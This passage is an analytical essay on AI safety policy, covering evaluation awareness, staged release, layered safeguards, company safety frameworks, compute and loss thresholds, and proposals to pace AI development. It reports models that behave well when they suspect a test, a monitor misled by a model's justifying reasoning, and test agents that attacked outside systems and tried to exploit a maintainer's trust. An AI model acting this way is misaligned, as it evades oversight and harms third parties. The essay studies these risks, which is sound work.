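Opus 5.5's zero deserves more trust than GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 held back mainly when the attack looked difficult and might attack if the job were easier. But the number of runs limits even Opus 5.5's result. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% suggests about 300 runs per model, so by the rule of three, Opus 5.5's true rate could be as high as 1%.

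### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the rates fell among Anthropic's models because the newer ones behave better or because they are better at spotting tests. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended), while its successors did so much more often.

In 96% of runs in one later test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

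Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no failures. The rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than 0.3%. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of trials, only 40 trials reveal what it does otherwise. The limit is then

3 / 40 = 7.5%

which is 25 times as high. A developer may have promised to delay release after a bad result, but the promise does little good if the model behaves well only in the test.

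This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it is, or believe it and behave no differently. Some models also suspect a simulation during real use, and if they did so as often as in tests, the tests would be more representative. Suspicion can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. It might have attacked less if it had thought the targets were real, though its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

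Testers need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an AI investigator to examine the model's internal states during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, the investigator found that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. One way to find out is to suppress the internal signals of test awareness and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some cases. Developers should publish this comparison with every clean result, because readers otherwise can't tell how far to discount it.

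### Limiting exposure

Some safeguards work even if nobody knows what will go wrong. After the July incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access, and it is adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

Releasing a model in stages limits harm among the public in a similar way. Suppose a model has an unknown fault that causes a failure once in 100,000 uses. Ten thousand tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. If the company then allows a million uses before opening the model to 100 million, it should expect about 10 failures instead of 1,000. If users report one failure in five, the chance of at least one report is

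1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The first stage also shows how the model behaves with real users, which a recognisable test can't. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and found no strong evidence of misuse during that time. But a short first stage would miss a harm that develops slowly, as asbestosis does, and even a single failure during that stage would be unacceptable if it could be catastrophic.

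Companies can also limit who gets access to a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and refuses certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, though its filters also block some harmless requests. Vetted users can get Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in those fields. Vetting keeps dangerous tools from people with bad intentions, but it does less about a model that misbehaves by itself, as in July, when the user was a government safety institute.

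A company must be able to withdraw a model when a fault comes to light. OpenAI could begin withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on its own computers and the previous version was still available. Withdrawal gets harder once people depend on a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot altogether in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored access for paying customers within days. To keep withdrawal possible, a company should store earlier versions and practise switching customers to them.

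### What machine-checked proofs cover

A mathematical proof isn't limited by the rule of three because it covers every case at once. Engineers precisely state a property of a program, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and write a proof of it, which a small checking program verifies step by step. The whole process can be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

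Each proof covers only the property and conditions in its statement. Suppose engineers prove that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and a program that never crashes may still give wrong answers.

Proofs of this kind also protect only the software around an AI model, so they don't protect people from the model's own decisions. Nobody knows how to state "this model does not deceive people" as a precise property of its internal numbers. The online shop in the earlier example could prove that its payment system never issues a refund without a warehouse scan, but the system would still issue one if a dishonest worker scanned an empty box. In the July attack, the agent used the permitted internet connection of AISI's isolated test system and tried to exploit a person's trust. No agent broke out of the system, so even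 a perfect proof that it was sealed except for that connection would not have stopped the attack.

### Layers of defence

Since every safeguard misses something, developers use several. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three layers, each of which misses 10% of such actions. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If they all miss the same actions, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

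Most real cases lie in between, and a small overlap matters a great deal. Suppose 1% of harmful actions are of a kind that defeats every layer. For each layer still to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 9.1% of the rest. If those misses are independent, the share that gets through is

1% + 99% × 0.091³ ≈ 1.07%

or nearly 11 times the figure for fully independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to 1.01%. A developer in this position should spend its money on a different kind of safeguard that catches some of that 1%, even if it is less accurate overall.

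Layers of safeguards fail together when they rely on the same evidence. The faulty justification that led a model to act may also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Checking the model's actions without relying on its explanation would be more independent.

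Arguments for safety can have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. These include the company's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. If both rely on tests that the models recognised as tests, they are less independent than they seem. The report lists undetected test awareness as a limitation.

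In July the model's training failed to restrain it, the developers' filters were off, and AISI had no monitor for watching the agents as they worked. The safeguards that worked were general network monitoring and a maintainer who read the code before accepting it. Neither relied on what the model said about itself, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases the safeguards only narrowly succeeded and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might write code that the maintainer would accept.

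## Company commitments and laws that change with the evidence

Safeguards that suit this year's AI models may not suit next year's, so the rules that require them have to change too. An adaptable rule needs a threshold, a measurement, a duty, somebody with the power to act, and a date for revision. Suppose the online shop adopts the refund limit suggested earlier. The threshold is $5,000 in an hour, the measurement is the payment system's running total, and the duty is to get an employee's approval for refunds past that threshold. The manager on shift can switch the agent off without asking the sales department. Every January, the managers review the past year's refunds and decide whether $5,000 is still the right figure.

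A missing part can make the rest useless. If only the sales director can switch the agent off, and the director's bonus depends on fast refunds, the director may leave it on during a fraud. If the shop grows tenfold and nobody revises the limit, staff will spend all day approving refunds and will soon stop reading the requests. But allowing revisions is also risky, because managers who find the limit annoying can raise it.

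### The companies' own rules

Frontier AI companies set rules of this kind for themselves in their frontier safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably dangerous without enough safeguards, then ties decisions about development and release to tests for those capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had done the same by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

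Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The rewritten policy has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for models with enough access to sabotage the training of their successors, and for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. At the weapons threshold, Anthropic must at least keep the filters, access controls and security it already has. At the other two, it must mainly explain the risk and pursue goals it has published. It must also report publicly every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

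Anthropic's published goals are not binding, but they are specific enough for outsiders to track. One was to build an automated system that is at least as good at finding ways around the company's weapons filters as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company, by its own assessment, met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target.

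OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and has added manipulation and misalignment to the risks they cover.

The weakest part of the safety frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind is the power to act on safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for letting executives overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews its test results, and Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes. The index also finds that company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

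### Grades and broken pledges

For the Summer 2026 edition of the index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Grades were lowest, at D+ or below, for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for preventing extinction or a permanent loss of control.

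The Institute is not a neutral examiner. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it has since published a statement condemning Anthropic's "reckless race" towards AI that improves itself. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the Institute's concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. A C+ is therefore best read as the opinion of seven well-informed people, most of whom probably already shared the Institute's concerns.

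The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified dangers. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing the old documents with the new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 rewrite removed that language.

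### Why the pledges changed

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

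The second reason is that Anthropic had hoped governments would act as models crossed its thresholds, but the US federal government mostly did not. The third is that one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

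OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly says that if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, though it promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind has said that how far it follows its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures. All three policies rest on the argument that a careful company that pauses alone will fall behind less careful ones and then lose its ability to do safety research.

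This is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described. The argument is reasonable for any one company, but if every company follows it, the danger is the same as if none of them had a framework. Only an agreement or a law can change that, so Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

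Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The first version limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", and the second broadened it. Williams and Freund also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they would rather a company admit the limits of its commitment than make a promise nobody would keep. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will drop similar pledges without adopting the new risk reports.

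A company can also pause without having promised to. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to do so, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, so its competitors and the public can't plan around it.

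### Which way the revisions went

Anthropic (2026) has a public log of its revisions, so readers can check whether the changes tightened or loosened the policy. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three, after one round finished three days late | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources | Tighter |
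| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Pause language removed, threshold for automated research raised, risk reports added | Looser duties, more disclosure |
| April 2026 | The trust that helps choose Anthropic's board can request outside review of risk reports | Tighter |

The timing of these changes is more worrying than their number. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that the standard first applied to one of its models. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

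Some of this has an innocent explanation. People often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they have to apply it, so revisions would cluster around deadlines even at an honest company. The longer interval between tests, for example, may well have led to better tests. Anthropic had also promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage whether or not a model crossed the research threshold, and its new risk reports cover some of the same material. Still, if a company can move a threshold as its models approach it, the company has to follow the rule only when it wants to.

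### Compute thresholds

Governments can avoid ambiguous capability tests by basing rules on training compute, which developers know before training begins. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

These thresholds age because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years it will take

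10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

The table also shows a slower rate, since such estimates are uncertain.

| Years from now | Sixfold improvement a year | Threefold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

A model that would only just exceed California's threshold today could fall below even the European one, which is ten times lower, in about 15 months at the faster rate or about 25 months at the slower rate.

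California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may already be out of date. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining, and according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure does too. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not count as frontier models in California. The company is still covered if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. A reply in the same discussion points out that the disclosure doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

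A legislature could make the compute threshold fall automatically by a factor of six each year. After three years, it would be close to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A university group using old methods could then exceed it with a model far weaker than today's chatbots, and would face the same duties as a frontier company. Compute is better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are dangerous.

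### Limiting pretraining loss instead

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which has recently been falling much faster than before. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would account for more efficient pretraining, because a better method lowers the loss even with the same compute. The limit would also change when safety research succeeded instead of on a fixed date.

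Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 versus about 0.90) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of a capability index (137 versus 149). A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

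Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that can never write the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite, though it could still be very capable. A subtler version might give the correct next word a probability of one in a billion, once in every thousand words. That would raise the average loss by about

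0.001 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.021

which would cancel roughly a year of OpenAI's progress at the pace before 2026. Auditors who could inspect the training data and code would probably catch the crude tricks. It would be harder to decide about a company that had changed its training method for a good reason and raised its measured loss in the process.

The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of simulated tasks for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies.

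Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure ignores advances outside pretraining and that loss is hard to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make the comparison fairly easily with a shared set of test texts. They would accept a loss limit despite its flaws, because companies could improve a real standard over time. But they note that the proposal leaves out who would judge compliance.

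Kaplan's alternatives also have a weakness, because a model's final capability is known only when the model exists. By then the company has spent the money, and somebody could steal the model. Compute is known before training, and loss can be measured during it. A regulator could therefore use planned compute to decide which projects need attention, loss to spot a model that is stronger than expected, and tests of the finished model to decide which safeguards it needs.

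### How Europe and California revise their rules

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not. These decisions about individual models matter more than the threshold, because they let the Commission correct a mistake about one model without waiting to revise the rule for all.

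California gives officials less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. This makes the rule more predictable and harder for an agency to weaken quietly. However, a bill can easily take most of a year to pass, and a compute threshold may become several times too high in that time.

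SB 53 also requires any developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If the developer makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This gives published promises some legal force, but the fine is tiny for a company with revenue in the billions, and the company can avoid it by weakening the framework first.

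SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the more ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy are probably not enforceable under the law.

Governments also postpone and remove rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a federal rule, in place for about 15 months, that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

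### Certainty for companies, and a check on weakening

Companies have a fair complaint about rules that keep changing. Training a frontier model takes months of planning and a great deal of money, and a company that learns halfway through that the threshold has moved may have to redesign its safeguards or delay the release. Advance notice solves this but makes the rule staler. If a regulator reviews a compute threshold once a year and gives six months' notice of any change, the evidence behind the threshold will be 18 months old by the time a new one replaces it. At sixfold efficiency gains a year, the compute needed for a given capability would meanwhile have fallen by a factor of

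6^1.5 ≈ 15

With a review every three months and one month's notice, the factor would be only about 1.8. That schedule is probably too fast for companies to plan around, and a regulator would need more staff to carry it out well. A sensible compromise is to change the threshold often but keep the duties stable, so that a developer knows well in advance what it must do if its model is covered.

Tightening and loosening also need different procedures. A company could be free to strengthen its framework immediately, but have to get approval from somebody outside the executive team, publish its evidence and wait for a set period before weakening it. The waiting period matters most when a model is close to a threshold. If Anthropic had needed six months to change its research threshold, the old threshold would still have applied to the models it was testing at the time, and the company would have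 had to write the case or publicly admit that it could not.

This design makes mistakes harder to undo. A threshold set too low would burden developers of harmless models for months, and companies might write weaker rules if they expected to be stuck with them. Europe's system of individual exemptions would reduce the first problem, because a developer could show that its own model was safe while the threshold stayed in place for everyone else. To address the second, a law could set minimum requirements for every company's framework.

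## Slowing capability work or moving its resources to safety

A company may do too little safety work even when its leaders want more, because most of the harm would fall on other people and any delay helps its competitors. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion, delays a model enough to shift another $1 billion in profits to a rival, and prevents harm with an expected cost of $10 billion. If the company would bear 5% of that harm, the safeguard is worth $500 million to it but costs it $2 billion, so it won't pay for it. Society as a whole would gain about $9 billion from the safeguard, because the profits the company loses go to the rival.

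Liability and reputation, however, give companies reasons to adopt safeguards. If courts made the company pay for 30% of the harm, the safeguard would save it $3 billion and be worth buying. A good reputation can also attract customers and staff. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. His account is plausible, but he has a strong interest in believing it.

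Legal liability and recruits' preferences put the least pressure on companies where the harm is worst. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, nobody could sue after human extinction, and recruits can reward only the practices they can see.

### Models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled an extreme case in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

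Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is tempting when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

so the leader can't be safer than Δ/e without provoking the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.1 and complete enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is at least 90%. Halving the enmity lowers this to 80%, and tripling the lead as well lowers it to 40%.

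In the full model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information also increases the danger, because teams take more risks when they know how strong they and their rivals are. This complicates proposals that rely on disclosure, although a company can publish how it divides its compute without revealing how strong its unreleased models are.

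The model explains why a company with a narrow lead finds it hard to be careful, but the 90% figure is not a forecast, because the model leaves out lawsuits, customers and second chances. Real companies overtake each other repeatedly, and a careless one may lose business long before it causes a disaster.

In 2026, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modeled the trade-off more directly. As Gan describes the model, competing firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, and a single planner can also make that choice in their place. Comparing the two cases helps separate the effect of competition from the effect of the trade-off itself, since even a planner with no rivals would not put everything into safety. Firms in the model can add resources to safety only by taking them from speed, but real companies could also take them from the compute that serves customers.

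### Anthropic's acceleration

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. METR, which was then partway through an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

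Most of that year came before Amodei's essay, so the finding isn't evidence that Anthropic ignored its chief executive. But the company had warned about these risks for years and sped up anyway, as the race models would predict. It may have done so without deciding to. METR guesses that help from AI explains about 80% of the current acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

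The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

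Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, and it would be a good reason for secrecy even at a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement.

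Other measures of the speed-up are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the code its engineers ship per quarter at eight times the 2021–2025 average, and staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be consistent with progress that only doubled. Suppose growth in training compute adds c to yearly progress and better methods add a. To double the total while c stays the same, methods must add c + 2a, which is

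2 + c/a

times as much as before. If c is between half of a and all of it, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times.

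Cotra calls this very uncertain, and the staff polls counted emoji votes, so the close match with 12 deserves little weight. But if experiments matter as much as labour, limiting a company's chips would slow its AI development. Its AI researchers couldn't fully make up for the shortage, and cutting the compute for experiments to a quarter would halve the pace of discovery.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In its stock market filing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed its early warning threshold. Crossing the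 threshold would not by itself slow the research, since the policy mainly calls for an explanation of the risk.

### Proposals to change the order or the pace

The oldest proposal is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom suggested delaying dangerous technologies and bringing forward those that protect people from them, a strategy he called differential technological development. For example, a company with a model that finds software flaws could give it to software maintainers several months before anyone else. Attackers would eventually get the same tool, but the maintainers would have had time to fix the flaws.

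The strategy doesn't require agreement on how fast AI should advance, and a single company or funder can start it. However, someone has to judge which technologies are protective, and that judgment can be wrong. In 1935, CFCs would have been judged protective because they replaced toxic refrigerants, and nobody yet knew that they damaged the ozone layer.

Others want to control the pace itself. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could support developing the means to slow down without yet deciding to use them. An appeal to government also fits the problem, since no employer could solve it alone.

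In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his September call. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may need government help, partly because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult.

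A slowdown is useful only if people do something with the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that period couldn't deceive people or act in the world well enough for researchers to learn much from their faults. Today's models can, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This implies that delay is most useful when models are capable enough to study and still weak enough to contain. Nobody knows how long that period will last. *Pacing the Frontier*'s signatories and Amodei both want time for technical work, whereas some campaigners would focus almost entirely on restraint. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but argues that giving up on technical work would be a mistake, even for people who expect it to be difficult.

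In November Amodei outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the pacing of frontier development. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation takes six months, a 90-day wait makes the cycle at most 50% longer, and probably much less, because the older model can keep helping. If generations shrink to one month, the same wait could make the cycle four times as long. The rule would therefore matter most if self-improvement began to accelerate rapidly. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

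### Moving compute

A government could also limit the compute companies use for research while leaving them free to choose what they research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to transparent safety work. That would leave no more than 5% for everything else, including capability research. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages. As a stopgap, a government could require 100% for customers, which would amount to a pause.

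Dean and Larsen give a milder example, in which a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The 66% seems to be the 64% from their invented company plus the 2% that serves customers but later feeds into training. The remaining 29% would be available for safety research, misuse filters and spare machines.

Such a cut slows progress by less than the percentages suggest. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so halving the research share leaves

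√0.5 ≈ 71%

of the pace. By the same rule, going from 66% to 20% leaves about 55%, and going from 66% to 5% leaves about 28%. A company's stock of chips also keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then 20% of the compute will equal the original 66% in a little over ten months. A share limit therefore has to tighten over time if its purpose is to hold research compute down.

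### Who should give up the compute

Gan's model starts with a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. At full speed, the company would take 18 months to get from AI that can do the coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Halving the share for capability research throughout would stretch this to 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

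The danger is a permanent loss of human control, and it has two parts. One part builds up with every month that the company runs a dangerous model, while the other comes from each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

More compute for safety can come from customers, which reduces their service, or from capability research. Only the second slows capability growth, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability but also lengthens the time spent at dangerous levels. In Gan's main case, the extra learning matters more, so moving a point of compute from capability research to safety cuts the hazard 25% more than moving a point from customers.

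That delay also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and may wait longer for chips. If capability research ends when the 18 months are up, its half of the compute becomes available, and the harm from the delay depends on whether customers can use it. The table shows how much the hazard falls for each unit of service that customers lose.

| What happens to the freed chips | Safety compute taken from customers | Safety compute taken from capability research |
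|---|---|---|
| All of them serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None of them serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, they do better to give up some compute now and get the rest sooner. If they can't, delay hurts them little, and capability research should give up compute as well. The better choice changes when customers' eventual share is about 63.5%.

The case for taking compute from capability research is also stronger when the safety programme is large, because each further cut hurts customers more as their share shrinks. It is stronger too when a company already spends most of its compute on research. In Gan's model, once capability research uses more than about 64% of compute, taking compute from it causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. The developer whose accounts show at least 73% of compute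 spending going to uses other than serving paying customers may be above that level. Some of that spending went to safety and other internal uses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that real companies should take at least part of the compute from capability research.

The fall in catastrophe probability described earlier, from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, comes from taking compute for safety only from customers, mostly early in the period. H falls by nearly half, from 1.39 to 0.71 or from 0.29 to 0.15. Moving compute early helps because knowledge gained in the first months protects people for the rest of the period. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

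These results come from an assumed scenario. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, as that group had judged it would. Safety research works well in the model largely because Gan assumed it would. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, slowing capability research would raise the risk, since the company would spend longer in danger and learn little. The main case also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months.

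### The case against slowing down

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers had mixed reactions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

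The suspicion is reasonable, because audits cost a small company a larger part of its budget and a joint slowdown could preserve the present ranking. Amodei himself recommends coordination because developers could then slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A government could reduce the problem by limiting only companies at the frontier, so that challengers could keep catching up. But a smaller lead makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, so regulators would have to extend the limits to challengers as soon as they got close.

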